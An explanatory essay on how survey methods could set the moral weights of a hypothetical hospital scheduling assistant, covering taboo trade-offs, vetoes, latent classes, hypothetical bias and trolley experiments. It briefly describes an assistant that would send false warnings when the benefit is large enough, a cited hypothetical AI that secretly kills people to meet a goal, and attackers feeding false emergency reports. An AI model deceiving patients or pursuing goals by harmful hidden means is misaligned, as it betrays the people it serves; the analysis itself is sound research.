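The hospital's formula subtracts a fixed number of timely treatments for each lie, so the assistant will tell any lie that gets enough extra patients treated. But many people think a hospital must not lie to its patients to fill its appointments, however many more patients would be treated.

In the choice survey, every ten extra patients treated in time added 0.4 to an option's score, and a false warning subtracted 1.2. A false warning that gets 50 extra patients treated in time scores 2.0 − 1.2 = +0.8, and the logit formula predicts that 69% of people would choose it. But if 40% of people would never accept a false warning, support can't exceed 60%, however many patients benefit.

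The hospital might not notice the mistake. Suppose the other 60% do weigh the lie against the patients, with a weight of +1.0 for every ten patients and −1.5 for the false warning:

| Extra patients thanks to the lie | Support if everyone has the same weights | Support if 40% always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 50% | 49% |
| 40 | 60% | 55% |
| 50 | 69% | 58% |
| 100 | 94% | 60% |

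Between 20 and 40 patients, the two columns differ by at most five percentage points, a gap that a small survey could easily miss. The hospital would conclude that a lie is worth 30 patients, but nobody holds that view. The people who weigh the lie would accept it for anything over 15 patients, and the rest would never accept it. Researchers should therefore include some questions with very large benefits and check whether the same people refuse every time.

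### Priorities, vetoes and thresholds

One alternative is a strict order of priorities. Economists call it lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The assistant would compare its options on honesty and use the number of patients only to break ties. Overbooking and plain reminders are both honest, so overbooking would win by 830 to 800. (The vehicle function of Gros and colleagues has one such step, since it ranks every mild outcome above every severe one.)

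A strict order works badly if the top priority is a matter of degree. Suppose the hospital measures honesty by the chance that a message misleads someone. If the announcement about overbooking is even slightly more likely to mislead a patient than a plain reminder is, the assistant will send plain reminders, and 30 more patients per 1,000 will miss timely treatment.

A veto avoids this by making honesty a yes-or-no question. The assistant discards every option that involves a deliberate falsehood and ranks the rest by the number of patients. Aliman and Kester leave room for a veto by allowing legal rules and norms to constrain their weighted sum. The hospital would still have to define a deliberate falsehood and decide what the assistant should do if every option breaks some rule.

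The hospital could also set a threshold, allowing the lie only if it gets at least 50 more patients treated than the best honest option. This has the same effect as a weight that subtracts 50 from the lie's score, except when there is a tie. A threshold differs from a weight only if it limits which benefits count. For example, the hospital could let the assistant lie to prevent deaths, but not to save any amount of money or waiting time. A weighted sum can't enforce that rule, because enough dollars or minutes would outweigh the lie.

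### Taboo trade-offs

In 1997, the psychologists Fiske and Tetlock introduced the term "taboo trade-off" for a comparison that violates people's deep moral intuitions. Usually, someone gives up a "sacred" value, such as life or friendship, for a "secular" one, such as money.

*Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) borrows the example of a government that would spend €2 million to save a life and would also torture a suspected terrorist to save a life. If a single scale measures the value of everything, the government should also be willing to torture a suspect to prevent €2 million of property damage. Most people would reject that, even if they accepted the other two exchanges. Psychologists call torturing someone to save a life a tragic trade-off, because it sets one sacred value against another.

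Tetlock and colleagues found that merely reading about taboo trade-offs made people express outrage and say they were more inclined to volunteer for a good cause. But the outrage depends on how the trade-off is described. In one survey, people read about a government that planned to spend $100 million less on cleaning up a waste site, saving 200 lives instead of 400, and to use the money to cut taxes and the deficit. Between 35% and 72% of people agreed with the plan, depending on the wording. Support was much higher when the description added that the government had concluded the plan was morally right.

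The hospital's choice between honesty and timely treatment is probably tragic and not taboo. It would become taboo if the hospital lied to save money. Chorus and colleagues add a penalty for such cases to the usual weighted sum:

V = Σ βₘ · xₘ + Σ τₘₙ · Iₘₙ

Here *xₘ* is the change in attribute *m* compared with the status quo, and *βₘ* is its weight. *Iₘₙ* is 1 if the option worsens a sacred attribute *m* and improves a secular attribute *n*, and 0 otherwise. The penalty *τₘₙ* should be negative. It applies in only one direction, so there is no penalty for spending money to become more honest.

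Suppose a false warning has a weight of −1.2, each $10,000 saved has a weight of +0.1, and the penalty for a taboo trade-off is −0.8. A false warning that saves $150,000 scores +0.3 without the penalty and −0.5 with it, so predicted support falls from 57% to 38%. If the false warning saved more than $200,000, predicted support would still exceed 50% with the penalty. Chorus and colleagues intend the model to penalize some means without ruling any out, because they assume that people dislike taboo trade-offs but don't always refuse them.

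They tested it on Dutch car commuters' choices about road schemes that could, for example, lower a tax but increase deaths, and found a sizeable penalty. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, also found such a penalty in two Dutch health experiments, one about health insurance and the other about organ transplants. In one of these experiments, estimated willingness to pay to save a patient's life was about 3.5 times higher under the ordinary model than under the model with the penalty. The ordinary model has no term for people's aversion to trading lives for money, so it counts this aversion as part of the value of a life.

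The hospital could make the same mistake. If every plan in its survey that involved a lie also saved money, the ordinary model would give the lie a weight of −2.0 instead of −1.2, and the assistant would use that weight even when no money was involved.

Smeele and colleagues also cite evidence that offering money to potential organ donors makes them less willing to donate. A weighted sum in which money counts in favour of an option predicts the opposite.

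The penalty describes how people choose, and Chorus and colleagues don't claim that people should choose this way. It would be an odd rule for a machine because it depends on the status quo. If the hospital already sent false warnings to save money, continuing to send them would incur no penalty.

### What goes wrong with the standard models

Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies of moral decisions, choice models and machine learning. They concluded that standard choice models are likely to give wrong results for moral choices.

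One of their complaints is that the theory behind these models treats choices as self-interested, while moral choices follow norms about what is right. This seems to be more an objection to how economists interpret the weights than to the formula, which works the same way whatever people's motives are.

Their more serious point is that people facing a moral choice may not add up attributes at all. They may stick with the default, copy their peers or react emotionally, and researchers who fit a weighted sum to such answers can get misleading results. Even so, only one hypothetical-choice health study in the review tried a different decision rule, the taboo penalty.

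Smeele and colleagues also point out that choices alone don't reveal people's moral convictions. A person who always refuses the lie may think lying is wrong, doubt that it would help so many patients, or want to finish the survey quickly. The hospital would have to ask for reasons, as researchers do to identify protest answers. The review recommends combining choice models with machine learning, which can find patterns without a formula fixed in advance. A flexible model might well show that support for the lie levels off at 60%, but the hospital would need more than the choices to explain why.

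### When people follow different rules

A latent class model sorts people into groups by their pattern of choices. It estimates each group's size and weights at the same time. If a share *πₜ* of people belongs to class *t*, the predicted support for an action *a* is

P(a) = Σ πₜ · Pₜ(a)

For the hospital's lie with 50 extra patients, this is 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 97% = 58%, as in the table.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, use such classes to build an AI system that is uncertain about morality. They start from a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill, which Kyle Bogosian applied to AI. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is correct should score each action under every theory, then average the scores according to how much they trust each theory. Martinho and colleagues replace the theories with latent classes, and trust in a theory with the share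 of people in each class:

V(a) = Σ πₜ · Vₜ(a)

(The share of people who hold a moral view is not the probability that it is correct, so the system really represents disagreement between people.)

The researchers used a survey of car commuters in which 99 people each voted on 16 road schemes. A scheme could raise or lower a yearly tax by €300, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year, and deaths by five a year. The researchers found three classes of respondents. The largest, at 65%, cared about all four attributes, and most of all about serious injuries. Another 22% cared mainly about travel time, and the remaining 14% responded clearly only to the tax. A common statistical criterion favoured four or more classes, but they stopped at three because more would have been hard to interpret.

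Martinho and colleagues then compared two imaginary AI systems, one that used a single set of weights for everyone and one that used the three classes. The systems chose differently in only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies.

They rarely disagree, partly because averaging the classes leaves a single set of weights, as it did with the voter models for vehicles. That average can't represent a minority that refuses to make trade-offs. Martinho and colleagues leave taboo penalties and strict priorities to future work.

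Adding a strict rule to the average would cause the opposite problem. If the people who always refuse the lie score it at minus infinity, the average is minus infinity too, whether they are 40% of the population or 1%. The hospital could replace minus infinity with a large negative number, but then the result depends on the number it picks. Suppose that with 50 extra patients, the 60% who weigh the lie score it at +3.5. If the hospital sets the refusers' score at −5, the average is 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.4 × 5 = +0.1, and the assistant lies. At −6 the average is −0.3, and it doesn't. The hospital can't use the refusers' answers to choose between −5 and −6, since they would refuse in either case.

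### Measuring the means separately

The weight of −1.2 may combine several objections. Some people may reject the false warning because it is a lie, some because they distrust the hospital's motives, and others because they would rather a machine did nothing.

The agent–deed–consequence model of Dubljević and colleagues offers one way to separate these. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) reports that tests of the model found that people's moral judgements draw on all three elements. To apply it, the hospital could write eight versions of the same story, in which its motive is good or selfish, the message is true or false, and many or few patients get treated. Suppose people rate the true message 6 out of 7 if it helps many patients and 4 if it helps few, but rate the false message 2 in both cases. They treat honesty as a condition that has to be met before the number of patients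 matters. A weighted sum would wrongly add two points for the extra patients even when the message is false.

The agent involved affects how people judge an outcome, even if that agent is a machine. Aliman and Kester cite a study in which people judged crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe than crashes involving human drivers, whatever the cause. The hospital should therefore tell respondents that software will send the warning.

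Aliman and Kester call their framework augmented utilitarianism. It is meant as a format for writing down whatever moral views people hold and, despite its name, doesn't tell anyone to maximise happiness. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* describes virtue ethics as focusing on the agent, deontology on the action and consequentialism on the outcome. Augmented utilitarianism includes the agent, action and outcome, along with the person making the judgement. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that has to make all people flourish and secretly kills people until only a few survivors remain, flourishing and unaware of the killings. A score based only on the final state would not penalise the killings.

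To measure such judgements, Aliman and Kester suggest showing people a film or virtual-reality simulation of the whole event and recording how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. These measurements would then be added up over time and across people. This would capture reactions to the means as well as the outcome, but feelings and moral judgements can differ. Watching a surgeon amputate a leg is unpleasant even if the operation is clearly right. Aliman and Kester also presented no experiments with their proposal.

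Including the action in the function doesn't solve the hospital's problem by itself. The function could give every lie the lowest possible score. But Aliman and Kester recommend a weighted sum as a practical approximation, and in a weighted sum, benefits to enough patients would outweigh the lie unless someone adds a constraint.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews 67 studies that use the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In an ordinary dilemma, people choose whether to harm one person to save several. Those who refuse may respect the norm against harm or simply prefer not to act, and those who agree may care a lot about saving lives or very little about the norm. For instance, people with high levels of psychopathy are more willing to sacrifice someone, probably because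 they mind causing harm less rather than because they care more about the greater good.

Researchers therefore use four versions of each dilemma. The norm either forbids an action or requires it, and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good. The published dilemmas concern harm and care, but the hospital could adapt the method to lying (the answers are invented):

| Question | Overall effect of acting | Yes |
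|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant send a false warning? | More good than harm | 44% |
| Should the assistant send a false warning? | More harm than good | 14% |
| Should the assistant stop another system from sending one? | More good than harm | 79% |
| Should the assistant stop another system from sending one? | More harm than good | 49% |

In the model, people answer according to the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. This gives

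44% = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

14% = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

49% = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Subtracting the 14% from the 44% gives C = 0.30. Subtracting it from the 49% gives 0.35 = 0.7 × N, so N = 0.5, and the 14% then gives I = 0.6. These values also predict the 79%, which is a check on the model. (With real answers, software finds the values that fit all four percentages best.)

The results depend on which question researchers ask. When people say what they would do, they follow norms less and prefer inaction more than when they judge whether an action is acceptable. Gawronski and Ng found no clear difference in sensitivity to consequences between the two questions. Since the hospital wants to know what its assistant may do, it should ask people whether an action is acceptable.

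N gives the probability of a pattern of answers, not a number of patients, so the assistant couldn't use it as a weight. An N of 0.5 doesn't show whether people would still reject the lie if it helped 500 patients instead of 50. The CNI model is more useful for checking whether an apparent objection to lying is just a preference for inaction.

### From answers to instructions

The hospital could turn these findings into instructions as follows:

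| Finding | What the assistant does with it |
|---|---|
| Support keeps rising as the lie helps more patients | Uses a weight |
| Many people refuse at every number tested, and give moral reasons | Discards the option before scoring |
| People refuse only if the lie saves money | Discards lies told to save money |
| Groups disagree about which option is best | Asks a member of staff |

To apply the last row, the assistant could rank its options separately for each latent class and act only if all classes rank the same option first. Between plain reminders and overbooking, both of the hospital's classes prefer overbooking, so the assistant can go ahead. If the false warning is also an option, the classes disagree, so the assistant asks a person. Aliman and Kester also want a system that is uncertain between moral views to consult a person, and they object to letting the system decide high-stakes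 cases by its own probabilities.

But even firm rules often give way when enough is at stake. Suppose there is a gunman in the waiting room, and a false message about a change of room would get the patients out without alarming him. Most of the 40% who would "never" accept a lie would probably accept this one, because they were thinking of appointments when they answered. Philosophers use the term "threshold deontology" for the view that a moral rule holds until the stakes are high enough.

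A defender of the single scale could reply that the veto is a very large weight. This is correct if lives are the only benefit that counts, because a threshold and a weight then lead to the same decisions. But people who would lie to save lives may still refuse to lie so that millions of patients each wait a minute less. A survey is also unlikely to find the threshold, since hardly anyone has faced such cases.

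If the exception is written into the assistant, anyone who wants it to lie could also feed it a false report of an emergency. Aliman and Kester warn that attackers could look for cases that a goal function rates as acceptable but most people would condemn. Referring emergencies to a person seems safer but can be slow. Aliman and Kester recall Norbert Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory, whose owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. With ordinary appointments, the assistant can announce overbooking while it waits for an answer. With a gunman in the building, people could die during the delay, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether to keep someone on call at all times or let the assistant lie without asking.

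## How well do hypothetical answers predict what people do?

The people who answered the hospital's surveys never paid a levy or received a false warning, and no patient missed a scan because of their answers. They might choose differently if the money and the patients were real. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. They have measured it mainly in choices about money, because researchers can ask one group what they would pay for something and make another group actually pay.

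### Promises and payments

Studies usually express hypothetical bias as the stated payment divided by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. In a 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), List and Gallet found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.35 across 83 comparisons, using only studies that asked for stated and real payments in the same way. A few of the ratios were very large, which raises an average much more than a median. A larger meta-analysis by Penn and Hu in 2018 also found that people tend to overstate what they would pay.

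An equal bias in the hospital's two willingness-to-pay surveys would cancel out, however large, but an uneven one would distort the deception's weight. If people overstated what they would pay for honesty by a factor of 3 and what they would pay for timely treatment by a factor of 1.35, the weight should be 20 × 1.35/3 = 9 patients instead of 20. If the two factors were reversed, the weight should be 44, and the assistant should announce overbooking.

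One cause of the bias is that people who say they would pay $50 don't have to pay it. Carson and his colleague Groves pointed out in 2007 that people may also have a reason to exaggerate. If a charity asks whether they would donate to a new wildlife reserve, a yes may encourage the charity to start collecting, and respondents can decide later whether to give. The compulsory tax in the Exxon Valdez survey removed this incentive.

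People also adjust their answers to look good to the interviewer and to themselves, which researchers call social desirability bias. It probably inflates stated payments for honesty more than those for shorter waits, which is a reason to doubt that people exaggerate equally in the hospital's two surveys.

A third cause is uncertainty, because hardly anyone has considered what honest hospital software is worth to them. A respondent may agree to $20 because it sounds reasonable and realize only when the bill arrives that they would rather keep the money.

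Hypothetical answers seem more accurate when a question gives people little reason to flatter themselves. In research on delay discounting, people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. According to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, they make similar choices whether the money or food is real or hypothetical. But in one study, smokers were more impatient for real cigarettes than for hypothetical ones.

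### Paying to spare someone pain

Moral choices are harder to test, since researchers can't let participants do serious harm. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had participants choose between money and preventing a milder harm. They gave each participant £20 and said that another volunteer would receive 20 painful electric shocks. The participant could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken it, and spending the full £1 prevented it. At the end, the participant could multiply the remaining money by a random number of up to ten, so keeping the full £20 could bring in as much as £200.

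Participants met the other volunteer, who was working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock themselves. They then watched the volunteer's hand on a video feed as each shock arrived. (The researchers had recorded the videos earlier, so no one was receiving shocks at the time.)

The 20 people who faced this choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people only read a short description and imagined the choice. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and just 7% said they would keep anything.

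Part of this large gap may come from the form of the question. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money. The average and spread of the answers match what we would see if 24 people gave up everything and two kept everything. The other group could compromise on every shock, and spent about 37p on each. Some of the 24 might have compromised too if they had been given that option.

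FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 people to predict the result. About three-quarters expected participants to keep *less* money when the shocks were real.

In a second study, the researchers tried to bring hypothetical choices closer to real ones without real money or real shocks. One group read a longer description, and another worked through the 20 decisions on a computer. A third group also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money in each version than in the one before, and the third group kept about as much as the people with real money.

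So people seem able to imagine fairly accurately what they would do if the researcher gives them enough detail. But the computer version also split one big decision into 20 small ones, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the question's form. The third group had only 15 members, too few to rule out a moderate remaining gap.

The hospital's question about plans A and B is a few lines long, like the shortest description in this experiment. That may be enough to make people think of the rule against lying, but probably not enough for them to imagine a patient waiting another two months for a scan.

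### Mice and missed meals

Nobody in the hospital's survey would profit from the false warning, so a closer comparison is a choice to harm one individual for the benefit of several. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) based such a choice on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

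The participants, who were Belgian students, first answered ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, they came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of the 208 students recruited, 192 completed this part. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

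Gold, Colman and Pulford had already tried a version in which the victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage and the harm was the loss of a meal. Participants could click a switch to save five children's meals at the cost of one other child's. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, set their results against those from the mice:

| Willing to harm one to spare five | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
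|---|---|---|
| Mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Children's meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to act with the mice than the hypothetical answers suggested, and less willing with the children. The hospital therefore can't correct its survey's figure for support for lying by a standard percentage, because it doesn't know whether to add or subtract.

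Colman and colleagues suggest that pain may differ from other kinds of harm. People who are calm tend to misjudge how they will act when they are upset, and watching an animal about to suffer is more upsetting than clicking a switch on a screen. Mice and children also differ in other ways, so two experiments can't show whether this explanation is right.

Another problem with the mouse experiment is that many students suspected a trick. When the researchers asked them afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%. Only 12 claimed to have been completely sure, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Most students also said they had felt very uncomfortable. Even so, many of them made what the table calls a real choice while thinking there was perhaps an even chance that the shock was real.

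Colman and colleagues object to the deception itself. Students who hear about such tricks may distrust the next experimenter, and experimental economists have banned deception since the 1990s for this reason. (A hospital that wants to know whether people accept being lied to has an extra reason not to lie to them in the survey.)

Bostyn and colleagues cite several studies in which people were more likely to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than in written dilemmas. Participants in virtual reality see the trolley coming, but they know that nobody will get hurt, just as they do in a written dilemma. So a vivid presentation can apparently change people's choices even when the choices have no real consequences, much as the added detail did in the £20 experiment.

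### Different values or a different threshold?

The students may have cared more about the number of mice when the mice were real. Many psychologists would explain this with the dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that a slow, calculating process favours the better outcome and a fast, emotional one favours rules such as the rule against harming others. On this theory, pressing the button is a sign of the slow process and refusing is a sign of the fast one.

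Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, use the mouse experiment to argue that inferring people's moral reasoning from their choices in this way is circular. Researchers label pressing the button "consequentialist" before they have any evidence of how people decided, then treat the number of presses as a measure of consequentialist reasoning. A student might press the button by mistake or because they wanted to do something, and a student who tried to minimise harm might hesitate too long.

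Their alternative is a response bias. People may use a single decision process, in which they weigh the options and act if the case for acting passes a threshold. The laboratory setting could have lowered that threshold without changing how much anyone cared about mice. Cohen is not a neutral critic, because he helped develop a rival theory of this kind, but the point does not depend on that theory.

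The difference between 66% and 84% support for acting matters for the hospital's weights. In the logit model, these percentages correspond to log odds of about 0.7 and 1.7. If only the threshold moved, the change adds a constant of about 1 to the score for acting, regardless of the number of mice.

Suppose real conditions made people readier to act by the same amount in the hospital's choice survey. The weights there were −1.2 for the false warning and 0.04 for each extra patient, which gave a break-even point of 30 patients. Adding 1 to the score of the plan with the lie would offset all but 0.2 of the penalty for lying, so the break-even point would fall to 0.2/0.04 = 5 patients. Lying would then appear to matter a sixth as much, even though people might object to it as much as before.

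(The figure of 1 comes from students and mice, so it is only an illustration.)

The hospital can guard against this by using the four-version dilemmas, in which acting sometimes prevents a lie. People who are more willing to act in general will say yes more often to both sending and stopping a false warning, while people who care less about honesty will say yes more often only to sending one. The mouse experiment had no second question of this kind, and the numbers were always five and one, so its results fit either explanation.

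Quinlan and Cohen extend their criticism to the model behind those four-version dilemmas, because it assumes that people who attend to consequences always pick the option with the better outcome. This can't be strictly true, because people make mistakes. But the comparison between the two questions doesn't depend on that model.

### The average and the individual

A survey can get the average wrong and still show who is more willing to accept a lie than whom. It can also get the average right and be wrong about most individuals. Suppose 100 people say whether they would accept the false warning, and later face a real decision about it:

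| | Accept in the survey | Accept for real | Accept both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average moves, the order holds | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| The average holds, the order is lost | 40 | 40 | 16 |

In the first row, the survey understates support by 20 points, but everyone who accepted the lie in the survey also accepts it for real. The hospital could correct for the error if it knew its size. In the second row, 16 people accept both times, which is what chance would produce (40% of 40), so a person's answer doesn't help predict what that person will do.

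An assistant that uses a single weight for the whole district could still work despite the second kind of error. That error would cause more problems for a system that models each voter separately, like the one for automated vehicles, or one that lets each person supply their own weights.

The experiments with the £20 put different people in the real and hypothetical groups, so they can only show a difference in averages. The mouse experiment also tested whether answers predicted what individuals did, because the students who faced the cages had answered ten dilemmas beforehand. Students rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to harm one to save several. In the hypothetical version, each extra point went with 2.14 times the odds of saying they would press the button. Among the students who faced the cages, each extra point went with 1.35 times the odds of pressing it, which the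 researchers could not distinguish from 1 (no relationship).

A student one point above the average would be about 81% likely to press the button in the hypothetical version, compared with 66% overall, and about 88% likely to press it with the real cages, compared with 84% overall. These figures ignore the small corrections for age and gender. When most people do the same thing, their earlier answers can't improve the prediction much.

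In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Bostyn says that hypothetical judgement "appeared to be largely unrelated to real-life behavior". Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, showed that the data don't support a conclusion that strong, because a clear relationship in one group and an unclear one in another don't prove that the two relationships differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant, but the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They did confirm that average choices differed between the hypothetical and real situations. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, also dispute Bostyn and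 colleagues' reading of the data, but agree that studying hypothetical judgements can't replace studying real decisions.

A single choice is also a poor measure of anyone's tendencies. Gawronski and Ng call the evidence that such dilemmas predict moral behaviour "rather mixed", and point out that many studies used one question and one action per person. If *r* is the true correlation between two things, and the measurements have reliabilities *a* and *b* (where 1 means no random error), researchers can expect to observe

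*r* × √(*ab*)

If hypothetical answers and actual behavior have a true correlation of 0.6, but each is measured with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.3. Some of the apparent gap between what people say and what they do may therefore come from measurement error.

A newer and larger experiment avoids several of these problems. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports on 794 people who each chose whether to let two volunteers receive a painful but safe electric shock or redirect it to a third. This time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices "moderately", according to the study's abstract, but Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. On either description, researchers can learn something about individuals from hypothetical answers, but not nearly enough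 for a machine to act on a person's behalf without checking with them.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn writes that people's first decisions did not predict their second. This can be true even though two-thirds made the same choice twice, because chance alone can produce that much agreement. If 80% of people redirected the shock each time and their two choices were unrelated, 32% would switch (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

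People also gave reasons other than the number of shocks. Some thought the two people sitting together could comfort each other, and others preferred to leave the matter to fate. The hypothetical dilemmas left out who had already suffered, so they could not have shown how much that would matter. The hospital's survey has the same gap. People who accept a single false warning might object if the assistant sent one to the same patient every month.

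### Remedies for money, tried on morals

Economists have developed several ways to reduce hypothetical bias, and have tested them by comparing the corrected answers with real payments. A hospital that surveys people to set an AI system's values can't run that test on their moral judgements.

The simplest remedy is a warning, which economists call cheap talk. Before the question, the interviewer explains that people often say they would pay more than they really do, and asks respondents to answer as if they had to pay now. In 1999, Cummings and Taylor found that a long warning brought hypothetical votes on donations into line with real ones. List later found that a warning worked on ordinary collectors bidding for sports cards but not on experienced dealers, perhaps because the dealers already had a firm idea of what the cards were worth.

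A warning to respondents has to specify which way people err. For money this is usually clear, but the studies with mice and children's meals gave opposite results. If the hospital told respondents that people tend to be too strict about lying in imaginary cases, it would be guessing, and would push them towards choosing the false warning. It could safely tell respondents only that people sometimes choose differently in real life, and ask them to take their time.

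Another remedy is to ask people how certain they are and count an uncertain yes as a no. Champ and colleagues used this in the 1990s in a study of donations for removing old roads near the Grand Canyon. When they counted a yes only if the person was completely certain, stated donations came close to real ones. This makes sense for money because most of the errors are people saying they would pay when they wouldn't.

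There is no such default for lying. Suppose half the respondents accept the false warning for 30 extra patients and half reject it, and that the uncertain people in each half make up 15% of all respondents. Support falls to 35% if uncertain supporters are counted as opponents and rises to 65% if uncertain opponents are counted as supporters, so the choice of rule decides which side has the majority. The certainty question is still worth asking, because doubt seems to carry over into real situations. Students who had more strongly favoured harming one to save several in the hypothetical dilemmas had fewer doubts when they faced the cages. The hospital could let the assistant act on its own only where most people are sure, and refer other cases to staff.

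Consequentiality, the belief that one's answers could affect the outcome, is more promising. Carson and Groves argued that if people think their answers can't affect anything, they have no reason to prefer one answer to another, so economic theory can't predict what they will say. Even a small chance that their vote will count gives them a reason to answer truthfully. Carson, Groves and List later tested this with votes that had different chances of being binding. People voted much the same way whether the chance was small or large, but differently when it was zero.

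The hospital can give a moral question real consequences without taking anyone's money. Before the survey starts, its board could publicly promise to follow the majority's decision about false warnings for a year. Respondents' answers would then affect how the assistant treats patients, perhaps including themselves. The hospital could test how much the promise changes people's answers by making it to a random half of the respondents and telling the other half that the survey is only for research. If the two halves answer alike, either the consequences made no difference or the first half didn't believe the promise, so the hospital should also ask that half whether they believed it.

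The promise doesn't remove the wish to look good. With 2,000 voters, one vote will almost never decide the result, so a respondent can enjoy voting for honesty with almost no risk of causing a longer wait. An anonymous online questionnaire would help with the wish to impress an interviewer, but people can also choose answers that make them feel good about themselves.

Asking people what others would choose avoids some of this flattery. In a 2000 study, the psychologists Epley and Dunning asked American students about a charity sale of daffodils. Of these students, 83% said they would buy at least one, but on average they expected only 56% of their fellow students to, and 43% actually did. The students predicted others' behavior much more accurately than their own. Economists have used the same method to get more realistic estimates of what people will pay.

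Asking people what others would do is less reliable for moral questions. The people who predicted the result of the £20 experiment were asked about others, and most of them still got the direction wrong. Such questions also measure what respondents expect of other people rather than what they think is right. A patient who thinks that most people would accept the lie may despise them for it, and an assistant that relied on such answers would be following people's low opinion of each other. Colman and colleagues similarly criticise the mouse experiment for asking students what they *would* do but not what was right. In an earlier experiment with the children's meals, people's actions differed from their judgements about what was permissible, although the two were related.

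The remaining option is to use more detailed descriptions, which closed most or all of the gap in the £20 experiment and need no payment. The hospital could let respondents read the false warning as it would appear on their own phone, then hear from a patient who believed it and from one who got an earlier scan because of it. It would need to give both patients equal time, since a vivid account of only one could bias the answers. The hospital should also decide what it wants the extra detail to achieve, because in the £20 experiment more detail brought people's answers closer to their behaviour by making them more willing to let a stranger suffer for money.

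## Would people give the same answer again, or to a differently worded question?

The hospital asked each person only once. Someone who accepted the false warning on Monday might have rejected it on Thursday, or might have refused to choose if the questionnaire had allowed it. Reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again. A reliable answer can still be a poor measure of what someone values, but if answers change from day to day, the assistant's behaviour will depend on which day the survey was held.

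### The same kidney question, up to 20 times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer again when asked who should get a kidney. They recruited 30 people online for a first study and 82 for a second. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 questions about pairs of imaginary patients who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had been waiting. Six of the pairs came back in every session (twice per session in the second study), in a new order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Many participants dropped out, and the results come from those who answered at least 300 questions, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

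The researchers meant three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. They measured stability as the share of times a person picked the patient whom that person picked more often. (Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.)

Average stability was at least 99% on every easy pair and between 86% and 88% on the hard pairs in the second study. According to the abstract, people changed their answers to controversial questions around 10–18% of the time, though on the four pairs that really divided participants, they changed them 10% to 14% of the time on average. Individual stability ranged from 50% on a hard pair to 100%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

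The 14% rate is how often a person departs from their usual answer. If asked twice, someone with that rate will give two different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, people saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On one hard pair, for example, they averaged 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since the patients in one easy pair differed in all five features, as they did in the hard pairs.

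The best explanation for the unstable answers was that some choices were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43).

Close calls are the most informative questions for estimating weights, but they are also where people are most likely to waver. The hospital would learn little about where a person's break-even point is by asking whether the assistant may lie for the sake of one extra patient, or for 500, so it has to ask about numbers near that point.

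### Models trained on changing answers

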